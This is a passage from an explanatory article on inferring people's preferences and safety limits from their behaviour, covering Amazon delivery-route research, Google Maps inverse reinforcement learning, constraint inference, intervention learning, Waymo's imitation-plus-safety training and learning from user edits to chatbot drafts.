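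A second experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to simple tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated teachers could use only one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. The researchers measured how often the trained model rated a correct answer above one with at most one wrong call. With the feasible-set method, this rose from 63.7% with one teacher to 75.2% with all five. The Boltzmann method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing, because it rated frequent behaviour as good and most of the teachers' calls were wrong.

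In both experiments, the researchers knew the true goal and could see how far each teacher fell short of it. The method depends on that information, because a loose limit on the teacher's loss rules out few possible goals, while one that is too strict can rule out the true goal. If the driver thinks the roads are equally fast and values quiet at 0.85 minutes, the real loss is 0.81 minutes per trip. The declared limit of 0.6 would then rule out the driver's preference, even though it would have looked reasonable to anyone who thought the driver knew the travel times.

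When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on a validation test. This is practical for tool calls, where a test can count correct answers. For the driver, a test would have to score each trip, and whoever designs the score must first decide whether two minutes on a quieter road count as a loss.

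## Delivery routes and map directions: learning convenience and safety from drivers

Amazon had to make this kind of decision for thousands of real delivery routes. Its software computes a route for each driver, but drivers often change it, and Amazon believed that many of the changes reflected useful knowledge, such as where to park or when a street gets busy. It invited researchers to predict the routes that experienced drivers take, rather than trying to define a good route itself, hoping the predictions would incorporate whatever the drivers knew.

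### A competition to imitate drivers

The 2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which Amazon ran with MIT, attracted more than 2,000 participants and awarded $175,000 in prizes, according to MIT News. The "last mile" is the final stage of delivery, from a local depot to the customer. Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022) describe the data in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*. Participants received 6,112 routes that Amazon drivers had completed in 2018 in and around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. An average route had 148 stops and took about eight hours, with 3.6 hours spent travelling between stops and 4.5 hours spent at them. The data included the average travel time between every pair of stops, any promised delivery times, and the order in which the driver visited the stops. The organisers kept another 3,072 routes for the test.

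Amazon labelled 2,718 of the training routes as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low. The labels took account of delivery defects, driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, but Amazon did not disclose how it combined these factors. All the test routes were high quality. Amazon left the drivers' identities out of the data to protect privacy, so nobody could use it to estimate an individual driver's skill or preferences.

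Merchán and colleagues wanted routes that a typical driver would consider good, "implicitly factoring in quality criteria such as convenience, efficiency, and safety". The data contained no measure of convenience or safety. A program had to put the stops of each test route in order, and the score measured how much the result differed from the driver's order:

score = sequence deviation × (edit distance / number of edits)

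The sequence deviation measures how far the stops are out of order. The edit distance is the total penalty, based on travel times, for the edits that turn one sequence into the other, so the term in brackets is the average penalty per edit. Mixing up two neighbouring houses therefore adds only a small penalty. A perfect match scores 0 and a random order scores about 0.92.

A program cannot raise this score by improving on the drivers, because an exact copy of a driver's route scores better than a safer route.

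### Twenty-three extra minutes

The winners were the optimisation specialists Cook, Held and Helsgaun. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2022), they computed the quickest possible tour for each of 1,107 high-quality training routes on which no delivery had failed. These tours took an average of 10,853 seconds, while the drivers' tours took an average of 12,250, which is 12.9%, or about 23 minutes, longer.

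The figures exclude time spent at the stops, which is more than half the working day. With about 147 stops on a route, a stop sequence that saves ten seconds at each one would more than make up the difference. The drivers may have been minimising their total time, protecting their comfort or safety, making mistakes, or following instructions.

One likely reason drivers finish one zone before starting the next is the way packages are bagged. As the winners explain on the University of Waterloo's page *JPT Optimization*, Amazon assigns every stop to a zone with a code such as A-2.1E, and packages with the same code seem to go into the same bag in the van. Finishing a zone first lets the driver empty the bags one at a time, fold them out of the way and easily find the next package. On a route near Seattle, the driver did this even though the quickest tour saves time around a reservoir by leaving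 a zone for one stop and then returning to it.

### Turning habits into penalties

The winners' program starts with an almost random tour and repeatedly tries small changes, in which it removes three or four links and reconnects the pieces. It keeps a change only if the tour gets shorter and the total penalty for broken rules does not rise. It does this many times over and chooses the tour with the lowest value of

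1500 × penalty + travel time in seconds

A tour that takes 11,000 seconds and has a penalty of 1 scores 12,500, so it ranks worse than a tour that takes 12,000 seconds and breaks no rules. The researchers set the penalties themselves, at 1 for breaking a minor rule and 1,000 for breaking a major one. Because they did not fit these values to the data, the penalties don't show how many minutes a driver would give up to follow a rule.

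The rules came from three regularities in past routes. Drivers usually finish a zone before leaving it. They also tend to finish a group of zones with similar codes before moving on, and to visit the zones within the group in order. One driver went through A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then came back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C. Drivers also often visit zones in the same order as on earlier routes from the same depot. For each new route, the program finds the past route that shares the most zones with it, giving high-quality routes twice the weight of low-quality ones, and copies parts of its order. Several attempts to combine the orders of multiple past routes did no better.

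| Rules | Score on the 1,107 routes |
|---|---|
| None (quickest tour) | 0.0703 |
| Finish each zone | 0.0487 |
| Finish each zone, and copy the zone order of a past route | 0.0332 |
| Finish each zone and each group of zones | 0.0382 |
| The same, taking the codes in order | 0.0278 |
| The same, and copy the zone order of a past route | 0.0205 |
| The same, and copy the order of groups too | 0.0199 |
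| Use the driver's actual zone order | 0.0051 |

The last row is a benchmark, since the program would not know the driver's order in advance. On the hidden test routes, the team's submitted version scored 0.0248, well ahead of the second- and third-place teams, which scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. According to the University of Waterloo's page *Just Passing Through*, the organisers had asked for artificial intelligence methods that would outperform traditional optimisation. All three prizes went to teams that relied mainly on traditional optimisation.

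The drivers missed the delivery time Amazon had promised at 647 of the 163,177 stops on the 1,107 routes. Tours that kept zones together but ignored the promised times missed about as many. When Cook and colleagues added those times to their best set of rules, the resulting tours matched the drivers' less closely, and the score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215.

### Estimating the drivers' costs

Inverse optimisation is a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the observed decision solves an optimisation problem with known constraints, and estimates the unknown costs. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, applied it to the Amazon data. In their model, the driver chooses the order of zones with the lowest total cost:

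cost of a tour = Σ (θᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over every move from a zone i to the next zone j. The method learns the cost θᵢⱼ from past routes, while the researchers set the penalty Mᵢⱼ in advance. There are four steps:

1. Reduce each past route to a sequence of zones. If the driver visited a zone more than once, count only the visit with the most consecutive stops.
2. Set each θᵢⱼ to the straight-line distance between the two zones. Then, for each past route, find the cheapest tour under the current costs and compare it with the driver's. Lower the cost of every move that only the driver made, and raise the cost of every move that only the model made. Go through all the routes five times.
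3. For a new route, find the cheapest order of zones under the learned costs.
4. Find the quickest order of stops that follows this order of zones. To enforce it, add a large penalty to the travel time of any move into the next zone in the order, and twice that penalty to a move into any other zone.

Suppose the driver leaves the depot, visits zones A, B and C in that order, and returns. The model's lowest-cost tour visits B, A and C. Both tours end by going from C to the depot, so the cost of that move stays the same. If each adjustment is 0.1, the driver's three other moves fall in cost by 0.3 in total and the model's three other moves rise by 0.3, which shifts the difference between the tours by 0.6 in favor of the driver's. During training, the method also adds 1 to the cost of each of the driver's moves and subtracts 1 from all the others, so the adjustments stop only when the driver's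 tour has a lower cost by a clear margin.

Without the penalties M and with a more general training procedure, the method scored 0.0535 on the test routes. The researchers then studied the zone codes, found much the same patterns as the winners had, and used M to penalise moves between groups of zones or between dissimilar codes. These penalties and an improved training procedure lowered the score to 0.0302, which would have taken second place. The winners scored 0.0248, about 18% lower.

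The penalties were much larger than the initial distances, so they probably determined most of the broad order, while the learned costs settled the details. The winners scored 0.0487 just by keeping zones together, although that was on the training routes. The best versions of both methods depended on people noticing a pattern in Amazon's codes. Inverse optimisation has the advantage of condensing the past routes into a fixed set of costs, and it reached 0.0334 with only a fifth of the data.

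Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues interpret a rise in a learned cost as a sign that drivers find that move less appealing than its distance suggests. Among the costs that training changed, the average change was 28.6%. But a high cost could equally reflect a dangerous junction, a locked gate or the way the depot loads the vans. We can't tell from routes alone which of these explains a high cost, just as we couldn't from a single driver's trip records.

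A more recent method tries to learn how strongly people hold to their rules. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the decision-maker minimises

cost − Σ dᵣ · zᵣ

where zᵣ is 1 if the decision follows rule r and 0 otherwise, and dᵣ is the reward for following it. If the rule is to finish a bag before opening another, and dᵣ is worth 60 seconds of driving, the driver will break the rule only to save more than a minute. In three case studies, one of which used the Amazon routes, learning rules and costs together gave better predictions than learning costs alone. Someone still has to write the list of candidate rules, and a large dᵣ may mean that drivers like the rule or that their employer insists on it.

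### The minutes that nobody explained

The winners' travel times show how much of the drivers' behaviour such methods can account for. Finishing each zone before the next adds about 6 of the 23 extra minutes. Following the driver's order of zones adds another 8. The remaining 9 come from the order of stops within zones and return visits to zones.

Both programs order the stops within a zone mainly by travel time, so they have learned almost nothing about those 9 minutes. Yet a tour with the right order of zones scores 0.005, which is nearly perfect. Concerns about parking, awkward turns or crossing a busy street on foot would probably affect which house a driver visits next, but that choice barely changes the score. These choices would have been hard to learn from the data anyway, because few addresses appeared more than once and Amazon had blurred the locations.

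None of these results shows that the learned routes are safer or that drivers like them better. Cook and colleagues hoped the competition would lead to tours that drivers are happy to follow, but they measured only travel time and resemblance to the drivers' routes. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also measured how well their routes matched the drivers'.

### Whose routes were they?

The drivers may not have chosen the order of zones. Amazon gave them computed tours, which it did not release, and they adjusted these along the way. According to Larry Hardesty, the editor of the Amazon Science blog, the planning software already optimises for safety, experience, sustainability and efficiency. The winners also noticed the same patterns of codes on the lists of bags that drivers receive at the depot. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have recovered the drivers' behaviour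 or merely Amazon's planning process, and that no one can tell which without the undisclosed tours.

If the pattern came mostly from the software, a program trained on these routes is mostly learning the software's choices, which the drivers followed. It could still predict routes well. But a preference for quiet streets might come from a decision an engineer made years earlier. The drivers' own knowledge would be in their changes to the plan, which the data do not show.

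Other companies' records do show drivers changing the recommended route. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) studied 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai. The software's recommendations influenced the couriers, but the closeness of the next stop mattered most, particularly on complex routes and at peak times. Departing from the recommended route made trips longer than the predicted optimum, especially for inexperienced couriers. This suggests that some changes are mistakes or short-sighted choices of the nearest stop rather than signs of hidden expertise. But the study again compares routes by distance and time, so it would also count a careful detour as inefficient.

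In *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, Dieter, Caron and Schryen propose a way to separate drivers' useful knowledge from their personal preferences. They assume that many drivers share the same knowledge of traffic and parking but have different preferences, so a pattern that appears across many drivers' routes is more likely to reflect knowledge. This method fails when drivers share a mistake or a preference. The most common pattern in the Amazon data is emptying one bag at a time, which nearly every driver does. If they do it mainly for convenience, the method would wrongly treat a shared preference as knowledge.

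Dieter and colleagues trained a neural network on the Amazon routes to predict the driver's next customer. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 76% for a simple rule of going to the nearest customer in the same zone. An optimiser then looked for a better tour that differed from the predicted one by no more than a chosen amount. They reasoned that drivers are more likely to accept a route that resembles their own, but admitted that this is speculation without data from the field.

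### Google Maps and 110 million trips

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* applies the method on a far larger scale to choose routes between two points. It uses a map with about 200 million road segments and 110 million recorded trips for training. For each segment, the map gives a predicted travel time and features such as length, surface, speed limit and type of road. Google's researchers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, so they decided in advance that some trips were not worth imitating.

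The method starts from an existing formula that takes the travel time and adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. It then adjusts the reward of each road segment to bring the model's routes closer to the recorded trips. The model assumes that travellers are Boltzmann-rational over the next few segments, meaning that they consider every way to continue and are more likely to choose those with higher rewards. Beyond those segments, it assumes they expect to take the best route. Using ten segments for the first stage gave the most accurate routes in tests, and training was 70% faster than with a standard method that considers every possible path. Each region of the world has its own reward, trained separately.

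They counted a route as correct only if it matched the traveller's exactly. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned formula to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested in a smaller set of cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24.1%. The improvement looks smaller if partial matches count. The average overlap for driving rose from 69% to 72%, where 100% means the two routes are identical.

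Much of the gain came from giving each stretch of road its own adjustable reward, which required 360 million parameters. In the nine test cities, the hand-tuned formula matched 42.7% of car trips. A learned reward using only the general features matched 45.5%, and one with a separate value for each stretch of road matched 49.3%. Adding a neural network raised this to 50.3%.

A separate value for each road can capture things that no feature describes, but it does not explain them. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers knew the road was open and used it, so the model learned to give it a large positive reward. The reward compensates for the error in the map and gives better directions, but it would be wrong to interpret it as a preference for that road.

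### When the app has already suggested the road

Google recorded the trips while people were using active navigation, so they were already getting directions from an app. The paper does not discuss how those directions affected their choices. It says the model will inevitably learn some rewards that do not reflect travellers' true preferences, but attributes this to noisy and suboptimal trips that remain in the data.

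The effect could be large. Suppose the app always recommends the quiet road from the earlier example, which takes two minutes longer. On 80% of trips, drivers follow the app without thinking. On the other 20%, they decide for themselves and split evenly between the two roads, because they value quiet at exactly two minutes. The quiet road then gets 90% of the trips. With a β of 1, the Boltzmann formula puts the value of quiet at 2 + ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 4.2 minutes, more than twice the true figure. If the company uses that figure to choose its recommendations, the app will keep suggesting the quiet road, and the next year's trips will seem to confirm the estimate.

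Randomising the recommendations would reveal the problem. If the app suggested the busy road on half of the trips, the quiet road's share would be 90% when the app suggested it and 10% when it didn't, or 50% overall, and the formula would give the correct two minutes. Even without randomising, a record of the app's suggestions would help, because travellers who ignored a suggestion reveal more about what they want than those who followed it.

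Some evidence suggests that Google's travellers did not just follow directions. The researchers considered a simpler method that would choose among the five or so routes Google's mapping service offers for a trip, but rejected it partly because the traveller's actual route was often not among them. This is not conclusive, because the service may have offered different routes in the traffic at the time of the trip. The app's suggestions would also tend to favour routes that scored well under the formula it was using then. If that formula resembled the hand-tuned one in the comparison, the app's influence would have reduced the measured gain. That influence would still have made the learned reward a less reliable guide to what people want.

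### Asking drivers and testing the routes

Another way to learn drivers' reasons is to ask them. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) surveyed twenty delivery riders in and around Bengaluru about the problems they meet on the road. Some of their answers became questions that a language model answers for every leg of a computed route, such as whether it crosses a railway line or passes through a pedestrian area. Because these concerns are explicit, a planner can see why the system flags a route. But the system can only check for problems that the riders thought to mention.

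What people say they prefer can also change with experience. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between a reliable route and one whose travel time varied in a way they had to discover. Some began with a questionnaire that told them how long each chosen trip had taken, and they picked the reliable route in 57% of their choices. When they later drove in a simulator, they picked it only 34% of the time. Those who drove first preferred the unreliable route, and still did when they later answered the questionnaire. The first group may have changed their minds because they had learned more about the travel times, but a company that relied on their questionnaire answers would have planned for a preference that did not last.

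Dieter and colleagues describe a trial that would test whether learned routes help, but leave it to later work. One group of drivers would get routes from an ordinary optimiser and another would get routes that take past drivers' behaviour into account. The company would then compare the routes the drivers actually drove, how often they accepted the suggestions, and how satisfied the customers were.

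Accidents would be much harder to measure in such a trial than acceptance, which would be fairly easy. Suppose one route in a thousand ends in an accident and the learned routes prevent a fifth of these. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 350,000 routes in each group. The Amazon data set has 9,184 routes, including the test routes.

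## Inferring safety limits from what people avoid and correct

Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a way of driving is safe, but a model can also learn about safety from ordinary driving records, which show when drivers pass up chances to save time. If passing closer to pedestrians would save a few seconds and no driver ever does it, a model that already accounts for drivers' desire to save time can infer that there may be a rule against it.

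Constraint inference uses people's behavior to infer constraints, which rule out certain states or actions however much reward they would bring. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner already knows the reward, such as minus one point per step. They look for the constraints that best explain why people did not earn a higher total reward.

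### From unused shortcuts to forbidden squares

Their method applies the Boltzmann formula to whole trajectories. Without constraints, a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) has probability exp(R(ξ)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory. A set of constraints C removes some trajectories from that sum. The probability of N demonstrations is then

P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(R(ξᵢ)) / Z(C)^N

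if they all obey C, and zero if any of them breaks it. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so a constraint can raise this probability only by making Z(C) smaller. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability from the original model without ruling out anything a person did.

In a simple example, people cross a three-by-three grid of squares from the middle-left square to the middle-right square and lose a point per step. They move up, down or sideways, never return to a square and take at most four steps. Walking straight across takes two steps, and six other routes take four. The formula predicts that 55% of walks go straight across and 7.5% follow each of the other routes. But all ten recorded walks follow the top edge.

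| Square to forbid | Share of predicted walks it removes |
|---|---|
| Centre | 85% |
| Bottom middle | 22% |
| Either bottom corner | 15% |

The algorithm does not consider forbidding the squares along the top, because people walked on them. It is greedy: at each step it adds the single constraint that most raises the probability of the recorded walk, then repeats. It first forbids the centre. This leaves two routes, one along the top and one along the bottom, so the probability of the recorded walk rises from 7.5% to 50%.

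The algorithm stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by KL divergence, which in this example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the top route. Forbidding the centre reduces it from 2.59 to 0.69. Then forbidding any one of the bottom squares would reduce it to zero. That improvement is well above their threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm also forbids one of those squares.

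The centre may be off limits, since avoiding it adds two steps. The second constraint is much more doubtful, because the bottom route is as long as the top one and people may have liked walking by the window. If half of them had used the bottom route, the algorithm would have stopped after inferring the constraint on the centre.

Scobee and Sastry prove that the greedy procedure always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best combination of the same number of constraints. On a simulated 9 × 9 grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the bottom-right corner would move that way anyway. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the reward from walks recorded when the floor was empty, which helps keep existing habits from being mistaken for constraints. The algorithm found the obstacle,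 but also marked three squares as forbidden where there was no obstacle.

### Shortcuts that the teacher overlooked

The procedure attributes every unused shortcut to a rule. It would still forbid the centre if the ten walkers had avoided it because they wrongly believed that a locked door stood there. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, warn that constraint inference typically forbids everything the expert did not do. To avoid this, they use demonstrations of many tasks. People with other destinations cross other parts of the floor, and a square that they all take detours to avoid is more likely to be forbidden.

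Demonstrators with different tastes can help in the same way. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated ten walks by someone who likes grass and ten by someone who likes rocks, without labelling which were which. The program sorted the walks by taste while inferring the limits that both walkers shared. It correctly marked the water as off limits, but also some dry squares that neither walker had any reason to visit.

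More data can fill such gaps, and some methods help users decide what to collect. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level. The method then returns a constraint that, with that confidence, is at least as strict as the true one, or reports that it needs more demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects new demonstrations based on what they would reveal about the constraint. Neither method would correct a false belief about a locked door if every walker held it.

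*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) assumes only that no small change would have improved the teacher's demonstration without breaking the rule. Its program learns from the demonstrations how actions move the robot, then simulates slightly different movements that would have earned more reward and uses these as evidence of what the rule forbids. The robot never has to carry out these movements, whereas the main earlier method that learned from fixed records needed examples of behaviour that might have been unsafe. In simulated robot tasks, the new method recovered constraints better and led to safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed records.

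Because the comparison is with nearby movements, a driver's ignorance of a faster road across town should do little harm to the inference. Small inefficiencies are still a problem, because a driver who keeps two metres from parked cars out of habit, when one would do, appears to be obeying a two-metre rule.

Limits learned from a perfect teacher may still not suit another vehicle. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a learner cannot use safe demonstrations to distinguish states in which a failure has happened from states in which the teacher can no longer prevent one. On a road too narrow to swerve, a van that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. At that speed, a safe driver of that van never gets closer than 10 metres to a wall, so the learner forbids driving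 that fast any closer. A loaded van that brakes half as hard needs 20 metres, so it would hit the wall if it relied on the learned limit.

### Rules that people sometimes break

If one walker in a hundred cuts across the centre, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can't forbid the centre, even though the other 99 people took a longer way round. Forbidding it would give the whole data set a probability of zero under their formula. Adding more people makes false constraints rarer, but it can also remove true ones, because one person's violation is enough to rule a constraint out.

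Unlike a ban, a penalty allows occasional crossings. In the example, a penalty of 6.3 points for entering the centre reproduces a rate of one crossing in a hundred. But a robot that learned this penalty would cross whenever the shortcut saved at least seven steps, which is acceptable if the centre is a flower bed but not if it is an open lift shaft.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested several methods on simulated teachers who broke the rule in 20%, 50% or 80% of their attempts. The more often the teachers broke it, the more often the learned policies did too. An extension of Scobee and Sastry's method to continuous movement was the most robust, but its performance dropped sharply at 80%. These violations came from random actions, so they are probably easier to handle than real ones. Drivers who speed, for example, usually do it to save time,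 so their violations are all biased in the same direction.

Violations can help a model infer safety limits if someone identifies them. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked, including groups that break the rules to different degrees. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns a cost from trajectories marked as undesirable, without anyone having to say which moment was unsafe. *SafeMIL* (2025) needs only a few such trajectories alongside many unlabelled ones. All three make the work easier, but someone still has to recognise unsafe behaviour.

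### What a room shows about the people who use it

A learner may not need to watch people to infer what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually been acting in a place for some time before a robot arrives, so the state of the place already reflects their preferences. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact, even though Alice could easily have broken it while walking around the room, so she probably cares about it.

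The algorithm, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers everything Alice might have done before the robot arrived:

P(room | reward) = Σ P(past | reward)

The algorithm adds up the probabilities of every past that ends with the room as the robot finds it, and looks for the reward that makes this total largest. It assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational.

Suppose each step takes one point off her score, and the way around the vase is one step longer than the way through it. If she doesn't care about the vase, she goes around it 27% of the time. If breaking it is as bad to her as five extra steps, she goes around it 98% of the time. After one crossing, an intact vase is 3.7 times as likely if she cares. After ten crossings, it is about 400,000 times as likely. If the vase stands in a corner that she never passes, it stays intact either way, so we can't infer from it whether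 she cares.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms. The robot avoided the vase, and it also inferred tasks that nobody had stated. When it found apples in a basket near some trees, it harvested more. Simpler methods that penalise any change to the room protected the vase but never picked an apple. In another room, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was running. The algorithm inferred that Alice liked the train running and, mistakenly, that she disliked batteries, since either preference explains why she used one up. The mistake did no harm there because the robot still kept the train going.

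In a room where the vase was far from Alice's path, the robot broke it, while robots using methods that penalise change left it intact. When the researchers stopped telling the algorithm where Alice had started, the robot spared this vase too, because from some starting points she would have had to walk around it. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), gives the distant vase as an example of something algorithms should not be able to learn from the room.

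The inference depends on how long Alice has been there. If the algorithm overestimates this time, it still learns what to avoid, but it infers that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps must not want them much. By the same reasoning, a sink full of dirty dishes would suggest that nobody minds them. The method also needs a list of relevant features and a model of how the room changes. It misses things people value but did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the air.

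### When a supervisor takes over

A person supervising a robot gives more direct evidence by taking the controls. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, also use the moments when the supervisor does nothing. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, gives each action a in state s a cost Q(s, a) and sets a threshold B. It then adjusts the costs to satisfy three conditions as nearly as possible:

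- While the supervisor leaves the robot alone, its actions cost no more than B.
- Its actions just before a takeover cost more than B.
- During a takeover, the supervisor's action costs less than any alternative.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. They marked the 15 steps before each takeover by the supervisor as bad. HG-DAgger, an earlier method, learns only from what the supervisor does after taking over.

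| Driver | Supervisor's samples needed | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human | none | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

Cloning never learned to avoid collisions reliably. HG-DAgger needed the fewest samples, but it drove jerkily because most of its examples were emergency corrections. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy can imitate such corrections well and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them. Their own method drove almost as smoothly as the human.

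But the learner kept only 40 cm from obstacles on average, compared with the human's 68 cm. The supervisor had been told to intervene over collisions and jerky steering, so a smooth pass at 40 cm gave them no reason to step in. When a supervisor does nothing, the learner finds out what that person will tolerate, which may be well short of what they would choose. If the supervisor is tired or did not see the danger, the learner may not find out even that. Spencer and colleagues assume a consistent expert and leave other kinds of expert to later work.

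The timing of interventions also matters. In simulation, a supervisor who took over at the slightest error kept the car from reaching the varied situations it could have learned from, while one who almost never took over gave it too little to learn from. A supervisor between these extremes produced the best results.

### Why uneventful driving teaches little about collisions

Records of human driving are plentiful, but in most of them nothing goes wrong. If one ten-second clip in 10,000 contains a near-collision, a policy trained to copy them can fail on every such clip with little effect on its average training score. Good drivers also brake early, so the records rarely show what to do when a collision is imminent. Cloning also penalizes a 20 cm error about the same beside an empty verge as beside a pedestrian, because the records do not include how much harm an error would do.

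Waymo, the self-driving car company, tried adding that information in 2022. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to maximise

expected total reward + λ · log-likelihood of the human drivers' actions

The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car is at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and falls steadily as the car gets closer to either. The imitation term supplies everything else about driving, and λ sets its weight. The reward has more influence where the records contain little useful information.

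The researchers used a classifier to find the scenes most likely to lead to a collision or near miss, and trained on the hardest 10%. The table shows how often each policy hit something or left the road in simulated ten-second tests, and how far it drove compared with the human in the same scene.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance driven, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
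| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and safety reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, it did no better than that method and drove a shorter distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

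The simulation may have made the combined method look worse than it was. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so the controlled car could be hit from behind if it slowed down where the human driver had not. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, this kind of mismatch accounted for 15 of the combined method's and 6 of the imitation method's. The reward did not include lanes, and another 7 of the combined method's failures happened when it strayed into the wrong lane or merged badly. None of the imitation method's sampled failures happened this way.

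### Inferring the limit or writing it down

Those lane errors illustrate the case for inferring safety limits from behaviour. People follow far more rules than anyone thinks to list, such as keeping further back from trucks and slowing down on crowded roads, which are both examples from the constraint benchmark. Kim and colleagues note that writing constraints by hand is slow and prone to error. Even a simple rule needs a number, such as Waymo's one metre, and the right distance surely differs between a car park and a motorway.

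The drawback is that an inferred limit includes the risks people accept. If most drivers drive at 38 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, a method that never forbids what its teachers did has to allow 38. A written rule can be stricter than anyone's habits and can cover events that hardly appear in the records. Other people can also read it and object to it.

Testing an inferred limit is harder, because nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers observe. The benchmark therefore could not use real drivers as teachers, even though its highway task was built from real traffic recordings. Its demonstrations came instead from a program trained to obey two rules: a top speed of 40 metres per second and a gap of at least 20 metres. Policies learned by the benchmark's own method still broke the speed rule in 24% of runs and the distance rule in 31%.

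A written rule seems better than imitation for preventing collisions, because almost everyone agrees that collisions are bad, they are easy to define, and ordinary driving contains too few of them to learn from. Imitation works better for courtesy, comfort and most of the judgement involved in merging. Waymo's combined method divides the work roughly this way, but the two parts can conflict, for example when human drivers habitually pass parked cars at 60 cm. The result then depends on λ, which Lu and colleagues had to choose by trial and error.

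## What language models absorb from teachers and users without being told

A writer who edits a chatbot's draft corrects it much as a supervisor corrects a robot by taking the controls. The edits show what was wrong with the draft, but seldom why the writer objected to it. A model that could infer the reason could write the next draft correctly without being told the preference.

### Inferring preferences from edits

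Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a method called CIPHER that turns edits into short written descriptions of what the user wants. The language model itself stays unchanged. When the user asks for a summary or an email, CIPHER works as follows:

1. It represents the source document as a list of numbers and finds the most similar documents from earlier requests, up to five in the fullest version.
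2. Each earlier document has a stored description, such as "bullet points, brief". The language model merges these descriptions into one.
3. The language model writes a draft with the merged description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft. The program measures the edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the draft to the edited version.
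5. If the distance is small, the program stores the description it has just used. Otherwise it asks the language model to explain the edits, and stores the explanation.

CIPHER searches for similar documents because the same person may want a casual email to a friend and a formal one to a manager. To test the method, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user with secret preferences that depended on where a document came from. These preferences included having news articles retold for young children and Wikipedia pages rewritten as bullet points. CIPHER was not given the source of any document. The table gives the total edit distance over 200 documents.

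| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Knowing the true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Using a single description for every document produced worse summaries than learning nothing.

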